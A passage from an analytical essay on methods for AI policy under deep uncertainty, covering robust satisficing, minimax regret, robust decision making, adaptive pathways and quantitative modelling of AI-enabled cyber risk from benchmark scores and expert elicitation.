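| $1 billion | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| $5 billion | 52% | 82% | 0% |
| $12 billion | 91% | over 99.9% | 100% |

Any of the three options can rank first, depending on the limit. At $12 billion, the halt ranks first only because mandatory testing exceeds the limit in about one future in 5,000. Mandatory testing costs far less in most other futures, so a sensible minister would probably treat the result as a tie and choose mandatory testing.

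*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) examines whether this rule has a sound justification. The rule is appealing because the policy that is best under one set of probabilities may be disastrous under others that the evidence allows just as well. The philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy runs this risk, since he would have governments settle on their best guesses for the probabilities and maximise expected value.

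In a 2020 working paper, Mogensen and Thorstad point out that many rules for ranges have a similar weakness. They compare the allowed probabilities to members of a committee. Under E-admissibility, a single member can keep an option acceptable even if all the others think it terrible. Under the worst-case rule and Hurwicz's rule, only the most extreme members count, so two policies with the same best and worst cases score equally even if one does much better in all the moderate futures. Robust satisficing counts the moderate members too.

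"Most futures" has no definite meaning until someone decides how much weight to give each future. In the table, voluntary testing stays within $5 billion in 52% of futures. If the analyst instead spreads *p* and *s* evenly on a logarithmic scale, the figure is about 80%. These weights closely resemble the probabilities the method was meant to avoid. The statistician Leonard Savage pointed out that someone who puts a probability on each possible probability can average them into a single one. For example, an analyst who gives equal weight to every value of *s* from 1% to 10% is in effect using 5.5%.

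Mogensen and Thorstad suggest that the weights may not be probabilities, because weights are probabilities only if exactly one of the weighted items is true. If the evidence supports nothing more exact than a range, no number inside the range is the correct probability, and the weights only measure how much of the range supports an option. Mogensen and Thorstad aren't sure that this defence will convince people, and their doubts seem justified. Analysts who talk of "unknown" probabilities imply that there is a correct one, and the defence fails when the analyst counts outcomes instead of probabilities, because exactly one outcome will happen. The practical answer is to publish the weights and check whether different weights change the winner, which they don't at the $5 billion limit.

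Mogensen and Thorstad also ask why an option should only have to be good enough. Choosing the option that is best in the most futures resembles an election in which each voter has one vote, so similar options can split the vote. Suppose 60% of voters want a carbon tax combined with subsidies and 40% want only a tax. The combination wins if it appears on the ballot once, but if there are two versions of it, its supporters may split evenly, leaving each version with 30% and the tax winning with 40%.

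The same thing could happen in the testing example. Mandatory testing is the best option in about 82% of futures and voluntary testing in about 18%. If five almost identical versions of mandatory testing shared the 82% equally, each would be best in about 16% of futures, and voluntary testing would win with 18%. Robust satisficing works more like approval voting, where people can vote for every candidate they find acceptable, so all five versions would keep nearly all of their support.

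Robust satisficing could still allow a foolish choice. If two policies are acceptable in equally many futures but one is cheaper in all of them, counting those futures gives no reason to prefer the cheaper one. Mogensen and Thorstad suggest treating "good enough" as a minimum requirement and using other grounds, such as maximality, to choose among the options that meet it.

### When an extra option changes the winner

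Analysts often define "good enough" as low regret. Regret depends on which options are being compared, so adding an option that nobody chooses can change which of the others ranks best.

Suppose someone adds an international halt to the testing example. If *p* × *s* is above 2%, the danger is obvious, other countries join and share the cost, and the expected loss is only $2 billion. Otherwise the others stay out, and the expected loss is $25 billion. The largest regrets, in billions of dollars, change as follows:

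| Option | Without the international halt | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | 20 | 22 |
| Mandatory testing | 3 | 11 |
| National halt | 9.8 | 9.8 |
| International halt | – | 24.8 |

Adding the international halt changes the option with the smallest maximum regret from mandatory testing to the national halt, even though the international halt ranks last and the results for the other two are unchanged. The maximum regret for mandatory testing rises because its worst result, 13, is now compared with 2 instead of 10. A lobbyist could therefore get a national halt chosen by proposing an international halt that no government would adopt.

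Mogensen and Thorstad consider this a reason to define "good enough" by a fixed limit, such as an expected loss of $5 billion, which stays the same when the list changes. They also think a fixed limit suits catastrophes better. If no available policy could have prevented a disaster that makes the planet uninhabitable, every policy would have zero regret, but the disaster would still be a catastrophe.

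Lempert and his colleagues at RAND defend regret because decision-makers want choices that won't look foolish afterwards compared with the alternatives. That is a real concern for a minister, and it is not absurd to think that a missed opportunity matters. But analysts who use regret should first settle the list of serious options, then show what happens when they add or remove one.

### Minimax regret in climate policy

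A recent study by Rennels and colleagues shows how much the choice of rule can matter with real models. Economists use models to estimate the best speed for cutting carbon emissions. These models combine population and economic growth, the climate, the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from warming, and published models differ on all four. Rennels and colleagues combined parts of them into 100 models and worked out the best policy for each. They then tested every policy in every model, 10,000 combinations in all, and looked for the policy with the smallest maximum regret.

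The minimax regret policy cuts net carbon dioxide emissions to zero by 2050. About 80% of the 100 policies take longer, and 30% don't reach zero until after 2100. If all 100 models are equally likely, the policy that does best on average reaches zero nearly 30 years later than the minimax regret policy.

This is because cutting emissions too slowly can cost much more than cutting them too fast. Emitting roughly 500 billion tonnes of carbon more than the ideal amount causes about four times as much regret on average as emitting that much less, and the largest regret is about fifteen times as high. The highest regrets come from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth. Under the minimax regret policy, the highest expected warming is between 1.8°C and 2.6°C depending on the model, whereas across all 10,000 combinations it reaches 5°C.

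Rennels and colleagues also ranked the policies by average regret, to check that the result didn't depend only on the worst case. The policy with the lowest average regret also reaches zero in 2050, which they take as a sign that the finding is fairly general. But for a fixed list of policies and equally weighted models, that policy must also have the lowest average loss, as long as regret and loss use the same units. Regret is the loss minus the best possible result in each model, and that result is the same whichever policy the government picks. Aversion to regret alone therefore can't explain the 30-year gap. The gap may have arisen because the equal-weights policy didn't have to come from the list of 100, or because the study measures regret on a different scale from welfare.

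The study also assumes that governments choose a path once and never change it. They could instead speed up or slow down as they learn more about the damage, which might make a slower start less risky or an expensive early commitment less attractive. The researchers didn't have to say how probable each model is, but they did have to decide which models to include. Under minimax regret, that decision can matter as much as a probability would, because a single very pessimistic model may determine the policy.

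## Testing policies across thousands of possible futures

Robust decision making is a method for finding out where a policy would fail before a government adopts it. Robert Lempert, Steven Popper and others developed it at RAND for problems with deep uncertainty. An analyst tests a promising option in thousands of possible futures and looks for the conditions shared by those in which it does badly. Experts then judge how plausible those conditions are, so they don't have to supply a probability for every branch of the tree beforehand.

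### How the method works

The analyst starts with four lists: the uncertain quantities, the options, the relations that link both to the results, and the measures of success. In the testing example, the uncertain quantities are *p*, *s* and a value of *r* for each option. The relations are the formula for expected loss, and the measures are expected loss and regret. In his 2025 paper for RAND, Lempert recommends that experts, decision-makers and the public work on such problems together. A company might add lost sales to the measures, for example, and a hospital might add its own readiness to the uncertain quantities.

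If the first list of uncertainties omits something important, every test that follows can miss it. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty* (Marchau, Walker and colleagues, 2019) describes how forecasters overestimated traffic through the Channel Tunnel. Most of their studies ignored competition from low-cost airlines and how ferry companies would change their prices in response. Twenty years after it opened in 1994, the tunnel still had fewer passengers than predicted. Testing a thousand growth rates for cross-Channel travel would not have helped if every test left out low-cost airlines.

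A computer then generates the futures. To cover the ranges evenly, analysts often divide each input's range into as many slices as there will be futures, then combine the slices at random, using each one once. The computer calculates each option's expected loss and regret in each future. The analyst picks a promising option, looks for the conditions under which it fails, changes it to handle them, and runs the analysis again.

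In the example, mandatory testing looks promising because it has the smallest maximum regret. But in the earlier simulation, it did worse than voluntary testing in about 18% of the futures and worse than a halt in about 0.3%. The analyst might look first at the futures where a halt did better, because supporters of testing and supporters of a halt disagree about how seriously to take those futures.

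### Searching for the conditions of failure

This search is known as scenario discovery. The most common algorithm for it is the Patient Rule Induction Method (PRIM). *Evaluating rule induction algorithms for scenario discovery* (ter Horst, Steinmann and Kwakkel, 2026) describes it step by step. PRIM starts with a box that contains all the futures. It repeatedly tries cutting a thin slice off each side and keeps the cut that most increases the share of failures among the futures left inside. When more cuts stop helping, it tries adding thin slices back in case it has removed too much. In the example, it might begin by cutting away the futures in which mandatory testing lets through the fewest dangerous models, since none of those are failures.

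Analysts judge the final box by its coverage, which is the share of all failures that lie inside it, and its density, which is the share of futures inside it that are failures. A box around all the futures has 100% coverage but very low density. Shrinking it to a single failure raises density to 100% but leaves almost no coverage.

The testing example is simple enough to check by hand. Mandatory testing loses to a halt when

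1,000 × *p* × *s* × (*r* if mandatory − *r* if halt) > 9

because a halt costs $9 billion more. The gap in *r* is at most 0.4, so *p* × *s* must be above 0.009 / 0.4 = 2.25%. And since *p* × *s* is at most 3%, the gap must be above 0.009 / 0.03 = 0.30, which means that mandatory testing lets through more than 30% of dangerous models. Both conditions are necessary, but they are not sufficient. If *p* × *s* is 2.3%, for example, a halt wins only if mandatory testing lets through at least 39%.

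The table shows three possible boxes for 100,000 futures, of which about 283 are failures. It uses the same uniform distributions as before, and *r* is the value under mandatory testing.

| Box | Futures inside | Failures inside | Coverage | Density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *p* × *s* above 2.25%, *r* above 0.30 | 1,520 | 283 | 100% | 19% |
| *p* × *s* above 2.5%, *r* above 0.35 | 327 | 218 | 77% | 67% |
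| *p* × *s* above 2.7%, *r* above 0.38 | 46 | 46 | 16% | almost 100% |

No box scores well on everything, so the choice of box should depend on its purpose. If experts can rule out the largest box, they have ruled out every future in which a halt beats mandatory testing. The smallest box works better as a warning, because a government that finds itself inside it can be almost certain that testing is the wrong policy.

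Ter Horst and colleagues also discuss a third criterion, that a box must be easy to explain. The table treats *p* × *s* as one quantity. If the analyst gives PRIM only *p* and *s* separately, the smallest box that contains all the failures has *p* above 0.225, *s* above 0.075 and *r* above 0.30. Its density is only 10%, because the true boundary is curved and the box has straight sides. Some analysts rotate the data first so that the box fits better, but its sides are then limits on mixtures of several inputs, which are hard to explain to a minister.

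Another established algorithm, CART, repeatedly splits the futures in two. It runs without human help but often makes so many splits that the result is hard to read. Ter Horst and colleagues tried a newer variant that makes slanted splits, and it did no better than PRIM and CART on test shapes. For a tree with five uncertain inputs, a few lines of algebra are better than any of these algorithms. Analysts need the algorithms when a model's formula is too complicated to rearrange.

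### Asking experts about one region

Planners often begin with a forecast and then look for policies that suit it. *Structuring Decisions Under Deep Uncertainty* (Helgeson, 2018) compares this with working backwards from a policy, using a simplified example based on Boston's water supply. The policy was to leave the reservoirs as they were, and the goal was to meet all demand for water in at least 95% of years. A model showed which combinations of rainfall and temperature would make the reservoirs miss that goal, which divided all possible climates into "too dry" and "wet enough". Climate scientists then only had to judge how likely the "too dry" group was, instead of giving a probability for every combination.

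An analyst can do the same with the largest box in the table. The analyst can ask the engineer, the biosecurity specialist and the former regulator how plausible it is both that *p* × *s* is above 2.25% (about 1 in 44) and that mandatory testing lets through more than 30% of dangerous models. They don't have to agree on values for *p*, *s* and *r* to answer.

A rough probability estimate may be enough to choose between a halt and mandatory testing. In the futures where a halt is better, it is better by at most $3 billion. In the others, it is worse by about $6.9 billion on average, assuming uniform distributions. A halt therefore has the lower expected loss only if the futures that favour it have a combined probability of about 70% or more. Mandatory testing has the lower expected loss whether experts put that probability at 1% or at 20%.

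The 70% figure depends on the uniform distributions. If a halt is only slightly worse in most of the other futures, a much lower probability would justify it. A government that cares more about avoiding disasters than about average losses might also accept a halt at a lower probability.

The experts should also judge *p* and *s* together, because *p* × *s* is about three times as likely to exceed 2.25% when the two rise together as when they are independent.

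Helgeson also points out a drawback of dividing the futures so coarsely. "Too dry" includes climates in which the reservoirs barely miss the goal and others in which they miss it badly, and the dividing line may not suit a different policy. In the testing example, the futures in which a halt does better include some where it saves almost nothing. The method also doesn't determine which policy the government should choose. Helgeson notes that applied frameworks for deep uncertainty often have no recognisable decision rule, which can puzzle people who come to them from decision theory. A minister who knows exactly when mandatory testing fails still needs one of the rules for choosing between overlapping ranges.

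### Revising the option

Knowing how an option fails can help people improve it. Mandatory testing loses to a halt only when it lets through more than 30% of dangerous models, so one remedy is to have a second laboratory repeat every test. Suppose this raises the cost from $1 billion to $2 billion and lowers *r* to between 0.05 and 0.25. The highest expected loss is then 1,000 × 0.03 × 0.25 + 2 = 9.5. Since a halt costs at least 10, the stricter tests have the lower expected loss in every future.

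In the second round of simulation, voluntary testing beats mandatory testing in about 27% of futures instead of 18%, and by up to $1.9 billion instead of $1 billion. The revision protects the government if AI is very dangerous but wastes more money if it is fairly safe. Whether the revision is worthwhile depends on how plausible the experts find the two situations. The government could also begin with one laboratory and add the second only if the tests prove unreliable.

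### Adaptive pathways

A policy that can change in this way is called an adaptive pathway. The government chooses a first option, decides what to monitor, sets the value that will trigger a switch, and checks that the switch will still be possible. Climate and water planners use such pathways because they can't know today how high a dike will have to be in 2080. The Dutch Delta Programme, which takes an adaptive approach, planned to review its main decisions every six years, starting in 2020.

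Six years between reviews may be reasonable for the sea but is far too long for AI, so a government would need signs that appear quickly. In the testing example, it could secretly submit 20 models it knows are dangerous and count how many pass. Suppose it switches to a halt if seven or more pass. If the tests miss 40% of dangerous models, there is a 75% chance that it will switch. If they miss only 20%, there is a 9% chance of a false alarm. Lowering the trigger to five raises these chances to 95% and 37%. The check also can't detect developers who avoid the tests altogether.

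The right trigger depends on what the government wants to avoid. *How robust is a robust policy?* makes the general point that when and how to adapt a policy depends on how planners measure robustness. In the example, a government that looks only at the worst case would choose a low trigger, while one that wants the lowest average loss would choose a higher trigger because false alarms are expensive.

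A switch can also come too late. In one future, mandatory testing costs $13 billion a year and a halt costs $10 billion, with costs and risks assumed to be spread evenly over the year. Checking the tests takes three months. If the government then needs six more months to pass a law, it spends nine months under the worse policy, and the year costs 0.75 × 13 + 0.25 × 10 = $12.25 billion. If parliament passes the law in advance, to take effect only when the trigger is reached, the year costs $10.75 billion. Preparing the law early saves $1.5 billion in this future, but the effort would be wasted in most others.

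Some switches become impossible. Once a company has published a model for anyone to download, a halt cannot recall the copies. A pathway that waits for proof of harm is therefore much weaker for such models than for models the company runs on its own computers, because it can still withdraw access to those. The best signs are probably those that appear before release, such as a test result or a dangerous model that slips through the checks.

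### RAND's study of automation policy

The most complete use of robust decision making for AI so far seems to be *Managing AI's Economic Future* (Sytsma, 2025), which examines how governments can keep the economy growing without a large rise in inequality. Sytsma thinks the question is urgent because competition between the United States and China may spread AI through the economy before governments have a coherent policy.

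Sytsma's economic model has two kinds of automation. Horizontal automation replaces human labour in new tasks, as when a bank lets software approve loans that its staff used to approve. Vertical automation improves something that machines already do, as when the bank upgrades the software that already runs its fraud checks. In the model, a government can encourage or discourage each kind. Sytsma compared 81 packages of these incentives and disincentives across thousands of futures.

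He varied how fast automation proceeds, how much it improves productivity and how far tasks complement one another. Complementarity matters because if every product needs both automated and human work, the human part can limit output however fast the machines become. For each package he recorded the yearly growth of income and inequality, the regret, and the robustness, defined as the probability of achieving the desired outcome across the scenarios. He also looked for the input values at which a policy stops working.

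All the best policy packages included strong incentives for vertical automation, whatever the objective. Whether a government should also encourage horizontal automation or slow it down depends mainly on how hard it is to automate new tasks and how quickly automation spreads by itself. Several kinds of policy could produce moderate growth, but very fast growth required more specific technological conditions and policies, even when Sytsma accepted more inequality.

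He suggests that governments consider strongly supporting vertical automation and moderately limiting horizontal automation, particularly if they want to keep growth at or above its historical rate while managing inequality. They could do this through existing institutions such as taxes, professional standards and labour organisations.

The advice about vertical automation holds up across many futures, but all of them come from the same model, which assumes that the two kinds of automation are distinct. If a bank improves its fraud software, the new version might also be able to approve loans. A subsidy for vertical automation would then pay for horizontal automation too. Sytsma calls for better ways to tell the two apart in firms and industries. Until those exist, a tax office would have trouble applying his main recommendation.

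Varying a model's inputs also doesn't test its equations. Rennels and colleagues addressed this in their climate study by comparing 100 models. We would probably learn more from a second automation model, built by someone who doubts Sytsma's distinction, than from another ten thousand runs of the first.

The study measures growth and inequality, so it can't help a government choose between testing and a halt. Sytsma's other 2025 report, *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimates how valuable benefits outside its model, such as safety, would have to be to justify forgoing autonomous AI agents.

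### Proposals and workshops on AI governance

Several people have proposed using these methods more widely. *Decision-Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a two-part series on the Effective Altruism Forum, is meant to teach them to AI governance researchers. It recommends simulating how people, institutions and technology interact, then looking for policies that do well on several objectives at once. Supporters have also suggested using such models to plan for crises. If China blockaded Taiwan, where the most advanced AI chips are made, a government's best response might depend on whether the factories survived, how many chips it had in stock and whether its allies would cooperate. A model could try thousands of combinations of these conditions in advance and show which ones would make existing plans fail.

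Nobody seems to have published such a simulation for laws meant to prevent an AI catastrophe. Researchers have tested policies against a handful of written scenarios instead. *AI Preparedness*, by Janků, Bogerd and colleagues, presents 20 policy options for Europe that are meant to do well in five AI futures, and rates each option for urgency, political feasibility and difficulty. Five futures are enough to expose a policy that works in only one of them. But four uncertain quantities that can each be high or low have 16 combinations, so five scenarios can easily miss the combination that matters. In the testing example, a halt beats mandatory testing in only 0.3% of futures, and five scenarios are unlikely to include one of those.

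Partnership on AI's *Steering AI's Economic Impacts Before They Arrive* describes a workshop whose organisers also want recommendations that hold up in several scenarios. In one scenario, unstable work and underemployment spread without the rise in unemployment that would normally prompt governments to act. In another, AI and robotics advance so fast that jobs disappear before tax and welfare systems can adjust. An adaptive pathway that waits for the unemployment rate to rise would never switch policies in the first scenario.

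Lempert helped to run an AI governance workshop in June 2024 that used a different method, backcasting. *Applying History to Inform Anticipatory AI Governance* (Lempert, Welburn and colleagues, 2025) describes how the 12 participants imagined themselves in a good future and worked out how the world had got there. They included business leaders, technologists and two former members of Congress, one from each party. Most already had some connection to RAND or the Long Run Institute, the workshop's organisers.

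The participants read two scenarios set in 2045. In one, an AI tool supports local production and direct democracy at every level of society. In the other, people who have enhanced themselves with AI live peacefully with people who haven't. They had to explain which important steps between 2025 and 2030 led to each scenario, and what surprises helped or got in the way. They also studied three historical cases: machines that replaced workers, the economic effects of technologies such as electricity, and the monopolies of the late 19th and early 20th centuries. The discussion covered possible monopolies in AI, more flexible regulation and international cooperation.

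In backcasting, participants imagine a successful outcome and work out how to reach it, whereas robust decision making tests a policy to find the conditions under which it could fail. The organisers deliberately left out disaster scenarios, so nobody tested a policy against one. The workshop could still help with the first stage of a robust analysis, since an exercise like this can produce new options. Lempert and colleagues describe the workshop as a pilot. Next time they would let participants write the scenarios, use more data, invite a wider range of people and design the workshop to test whether the history helps.

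### Hidden probabilities

Critics can object that robust decision making, like robust satisficing, reintroduces probabilities through the weight it gives each future. The limits of the ranges can do the same. These weights and limits look like technical settings, so a minister may never think to question them.

In the testing example, a halt beats mandatory testing in about 0.28% of futures when the distributions are uniform, but in only about 0.06% when *p* and *s* are uniform on a logarithmic scale. With either choice of distributions, a halt wins only when *p* × *s* is above 2.25% and mandatory testing lets through more than 30% of dangerous models. The density of the box defined by these conditions barely changes, falling from 19% to 17%. The objection therefore holds for the share of futures in which an option fails, but it is much weaker against the search for the conditions of failure.

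The limits of the ranges matter much more. If the upper limit of *s* is 0.20 instead of 0.10, a halt wins in about 10% of futures, and it can win when mandatory testing lets through as few as 15% of dangerous models. By stopping at 0.10, the analyst in effect gave every higher value a probability of zero. When the failures all lie close to the upper limits of the ranges, as they do here for *p* and *s*, the analyst should widen the ranges and run the search again.

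It also helps to publish the break-even value, which doesn't depend on the ranges. A halt is better whenever the product of *p*, *s* and the gap in *r* is above 0.9%.

Info-gap theory, developed by the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim, sets no fixed limits on how wrong an estimate can be. The analyst starts with a best estimate for every quantity and lets the possible error grow until an option no longer meets a stated requirement. The option that tolerates the largest error is the most robust. If the best estimates are the midpoints of the ranges and the expected loss must stay below $12 billion, voluntary testing still meets the requirement when *p*, *s* and *r* are all 28% higher than estimated, mandatory testing when they are 66% higher, and a halt when they are about twice as high. If the loss must stay below $5 billion, mandatory testing tolerates an error of 18%, and the other two options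 fail even if the estimates are exactly right. The method needs no upper limit for *s*, but it does need a best estimate, which is hard to choose when sceptics and worried experts disagree by a factor of 250. A different estimate can change which option is most robust, so info-gap theory suits quantities that people can estimate roughly, such as the success rate of novices in a laboratory, better than the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster.

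Leaving out probabilities altogether is also risky. Marchau and colleagues report that many climate researchers think the evidence is too weak for reliable probabilities, while others reply that without any, non-experts will make up less informed ones. Similarly, a minister who reads in a simulation's results that mandatory testing loses to a halt "in 0.3% of futures" will probably take this as a 0.3% chance of having chosen the wrong policy. Sytsma encourages this reading by calling the share of scenarios a probability in the definition of robustness. An analyst who can't defend the weights behind such a share should instead report the conditions under which the policy fails and what the experts think of those conditions.

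## What AI safety evaluations add to the estimates

AI companies and government institutes run safety evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Experts can use the results, rather than general knowledge alone, to estimate *p*, the chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. But a test score is not a probability of harm. If a model solves 22 of 40 hacking exercises, we still don't know who would misuse it, how often they would try, how well their victims are protected or how much a successful attack would cost. Touzet and colleagues argue that such scores are inputs to a risk model and are not enough for a decision on their own.

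### The same scores, two conclusions

For their March 2025 workshop on AI and cybercrime, Murray and colleagues used five of the 40 hacking exercises in the Cybench benchmark. The experts estimated that the criminals would have a 40% to 65% chance of making malware with a model that could solve the most advanced exercises, up from 25% without AI.

Much of that spread comes from a split between the two discussion groups. On the fourth of the five exercises, the three members of one group whose answers counted ended between 55% and 60%, while the two in the other group both said 33%. The first group reasoned that many criminals have limited skills, so a model that solves hard problems would help them a lot. The second saw the exercises as isolated puzzles, unlike real malware development, and thought few people know how to use a model well. Discussion may have widened the gap, since one member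 of the first group moved from 40% to 55% afterward.

Both groups knew exactly which exercise the model could solve, so more exercises of the same kind would not have narrowed their disagreement. Murray and colleagues call the distance between a test result and its real-world meaning the "inference gap", and recommend tests closer to the real task. Uplift studies such as the Active Site trial leave experts less to infer, but these studies are expensive and can only cover existing models.

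### From a scenario to an expected loss

In December 2025, Murray and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, published a method for connecting test scores to harm. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied it to cyberattacks. It has six steps:

1. Choose harm scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack.
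2. Split each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage from a success.
3. Estimate these factors for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI.
4. Pick benchmark tasks that indicate how much a model could help.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if a model could solve tasks up to a given difficulty.
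6. Combine the answers in a Bayesian network and run a Monte Carlo simulation.

The four factors in the second step multiply to give the expected yearly loss, so modest increases in each can raise it substantially. If AI raised the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage by 20% each, and the chance of success by 50%, the expected loss would rise by a factor of 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.5 ≈ 2.59. The researchers use logarithms to calculate each factor's share of the increase. In this example, the chance of success accounts for ln 1.5 / ln 2.59, or about 43%.

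The first step can miss scenarios. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) suggests that one team regularly write detailed catastrophe scenarios and that insurance specialists independently estimate their probabilities and losses. American insurers already do part of this for terrorism. In one official exercise, they had to estimate what they would pay out after an imaginary car bombing in Atlanta, given the street corner, the amount of radioactive caesium and the wind speed.

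The cyber researchers built their baselines from police and industry data, mostly from before criminals widely used AI. These data are poor because attackers rarely publish their failures and victims often hide attacks. Each finished baseline went to one cybersecurity expert for review, and the researchers admit that seeing their numbers first may have anchored the reviewers.

The researchers considered more than 20 benchmarks and rejected most, often because the questions were multiple choice or another AI model marked the answers. They kept Cybench and BountyBench. BountyBench consists of 40 real software vulnerabilities for which companies had paid rewards. Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people), although several of the scenarios depend on it.

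The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. The nine worked on one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms, using the same IDEA procedure as the workshop. With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to provide up to 50 best guesses, with ranges and reasons, in each of two rounds. According to SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, the process took eight weeks and cost $10,000.

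In the Bayesian network, the starting node is the hardest benchmark task a model can solve. The chance of success at each step of an attack, such as breaking in or gaining administrator rights, depends on that task and on success at the step before. Each run of the simulation picks one expert at random and draws every factor from that expert's ranges. An expert who is pessimistic about every factor therefore produces some very bad results, which would be rarer if each run mixed different experts' answers.

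### What the cyber study found

The table shows how the expected yearly loss changes in each scenario when attackers have full access to the best AI of late 2025. At that time, the best models solved more than half of Cybench but only about an eighth of BountyBench.

| Attacker | Attack | Target | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amateur | Phishing to divert invoices | Small and medium firms | Higher |
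| One to three criminals | Data theft with bought passwords | Data-rich organisations | Higher |
| One to three criminals | Phishing for passwords to sell | Small and medium firms | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Overloading online services | Banks and other firms | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware | Small firms | Higher |
| About ten professionals | Ransomware | Large firms | Lower |
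| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage | Smaller power company | Higher |
| Leading cyber institution | Sabotage | Large power company | Higher |
| Most capable states | Espionage | Government and defence | Lower |

If a model could solve every task in both benchmarks, the estimated losses would be significantly higher still. No single factor accounted for most of the uplift across the scenarios. AI sometimes brought in more attackers and sometimes made their attacks more successful or more damaging.

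Only the small-firm ransomware scenario has estimates from human experts. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues used language models to simulate experts, and one person checked the results for implausible values. The largest uplift from the AI of late 2025 was for phishing by amateurs. This is believable because language models write convincing emails, but the two benchmarks provide little evidence about this scenario.

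The two decreases are probably at least partly an effect of the method. The simulated experts thought that AI might get in the way of skilled attackers. They also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline, which can lower an average even when the best guess rises. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the researchers fit a curve whose mean is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

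Suppose the baseline is 10 to 150 attackers, with 20 most likely and a mean of 40. A simulated expert who thinks AI adds 10% might answer 15 to 29, with 22 most likely, which lowers the mean to 22. The model would then show AI nearly halving the number of attackers, although the expert thought AI would increase it.

The human experts disagreed most about quantities without a natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers or the damage, and this disagreement was greater for harder benchmark tasks. Their combined distribution also had a longer tail of very high losses at higher levels of AI capability. Some experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were far from the group's average, but others barely widened theirs. One expert may have overlooked the baseline, giving a value only a third as large.

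Even if these cyber models were perfectly accurate, a government couldn't yet use them to choose between voluntary and mandatory testing. In the testing example, the policy changes *r*, the chance that a dangerous AI model is released without adequate safeguards. The cyber models assume that attackers have unrestricted access, so they have no factor that such a policy could change. Murray and colleagues suggest adding one for the chance that an attacker gets access. The models also assume that defenders don't improve their protection as attackers improve their methods. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers.

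The breakdown into steps may be more useful than the totals. In the human experts' scenario, gaining administrator rights is a bigger obstacle than moving between machines for attackers without AI, but the order reverses with the AI of late 2025. A security team can use this to decide what to protect first. GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* likewise looks for the main obstacle to a worm (malware that spreads by itself) as damaging as WannaCry or NotPetya. It identifies developing "elite exploits", which work against widely used software and spread without anyone clicking on anything. Testing a model's ability to develop such exploits would leave less to infer than a general hacking score does.

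### Language models in place of experts

Simulated experts are much cheaper than human ones, so it matters how closely their estimates match. In the small-firm scenario, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human experts' on average and at most 15% away. Their quantity estimates were up to 70% lower. Once all the factors were multiplied, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the simulated panel's. The simulated experts also sometimes gave a lower risk for a more capable model, which makes no sense if that model can do everything the weaker one can.

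Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, tested simulated panels more thoroughly, though Fritz also co-authored the cyber study, so the test is not fully independent. They gave five simulated experts different professional backgrounds and asked them to predict AI systems' success rates on three hacking benchmarks, with the true rate hidden. With two leading models of 2025, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other systems. But the panels' ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark.

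Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the March 2025 workshop with simulated experts. GPT-5.1's answers differed from those of the more worried of the two human groups by an average of 5 percentage points, while the human groups differed from each other by almost 17. GPT-5.1's close agreement with one group doesn't show which group was right.

The most useful result came when Lorenz and Fritz repeated the small-firm ransomware study and the simulated experts' estimates of ransom payments were too low, even compared with the baseline. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who do pay $550,000. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the two numbers and started from $165,000, although the question was about the payment when a victim pays. After Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, GPT-5.1's estimates were within 6% of the human median. The mistaken starting point is 70% too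 low, the same as the largest gap in the cyber study, so the same misunderstanding may have affected that study's simulated panel.

The models matched the human experts less closely on the ice-sheet study. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' median estimates of sea-level rise were about 65 mm, roughly half the experts' 120 mm, even though the study was published before the models were trained and may have been in their training data. A simulated panel is at least easy to rerun. When Lorenz and Fritz added newer observations to the briefing, GPT-5.1's medians fell by 11% to 28%.

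Simulated panels seem well suited to finding ambiguous questions before real experts spend weeks on them. They are much less suited to setting the width of a probability range, because five personas on one model are closer to one opinion than to five. In the ransomware study, different simulated experts running on the same model differed by only 2.4 percentage points at first and by 0.5 after receiving feedback, while the same simulated expert running on different models still differed by 4.4.

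### Asking for the total directly

A commenter on *Quantitative AI risk assessment* doubts that this multiplication helps. He would show cybersecurity experts the AI model, with everything known about it, and ask how much damage they expect per year. They could then account for effects that the risk models leave out. For example, attacks might multiply if they became very profitable, and companies that were losing a lot of money would improve their defences. He also rejects SaferAI's argument that narrow questions make agreement easier. He argues that if experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total, they disagree about the risk model that the organisers chose for them.

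SaferAI replies that experts find narrow questions easier, and that when asked broad ones they imagine different scenarios without noticing. It cites older research in which breaking a question into parts improved the answers, but concedes that multiplying the estimates for the parts may undo that improvement. It has not yet checked its models against real incidents.

The commenter seems right that a total built from narrow questions shouldn't replace an expert's overall judgment. But a government choosing between policies needs to know which step each policy would change, and a single figure for yearly damage doesn't show that. SaferAI hopes to ask experts for both kinds of estimate in future, which is probably the best solution. If the multiplied total is ten times the experts' direct estimate, either the model has left something out or the experts haven't thought through what their numbers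 imply.

### What a test is worth

A government could also test the next model itself before choosing a policy. The value of information is the amount by which this would lower the expected loss:

value = min E[loss] − Σ P(result) × min E[loss | result]

The first term is the expected loss of the best option without the test. The second is the average expected loss of the best option after each possible result, weighted by the probability of each result. The test is worth buying if it costs less than the difference.

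With the testing example's quantities at their midpoints, *p* is 17.5%, *s* is 5.5% and *r* is 0.6, 0.25 or 0.025 depending on the policy. The expected losses, in billions of dollars, are:

| Option | If the model has the capability | If it doesn't | Before testing |
|---|---|---|---|
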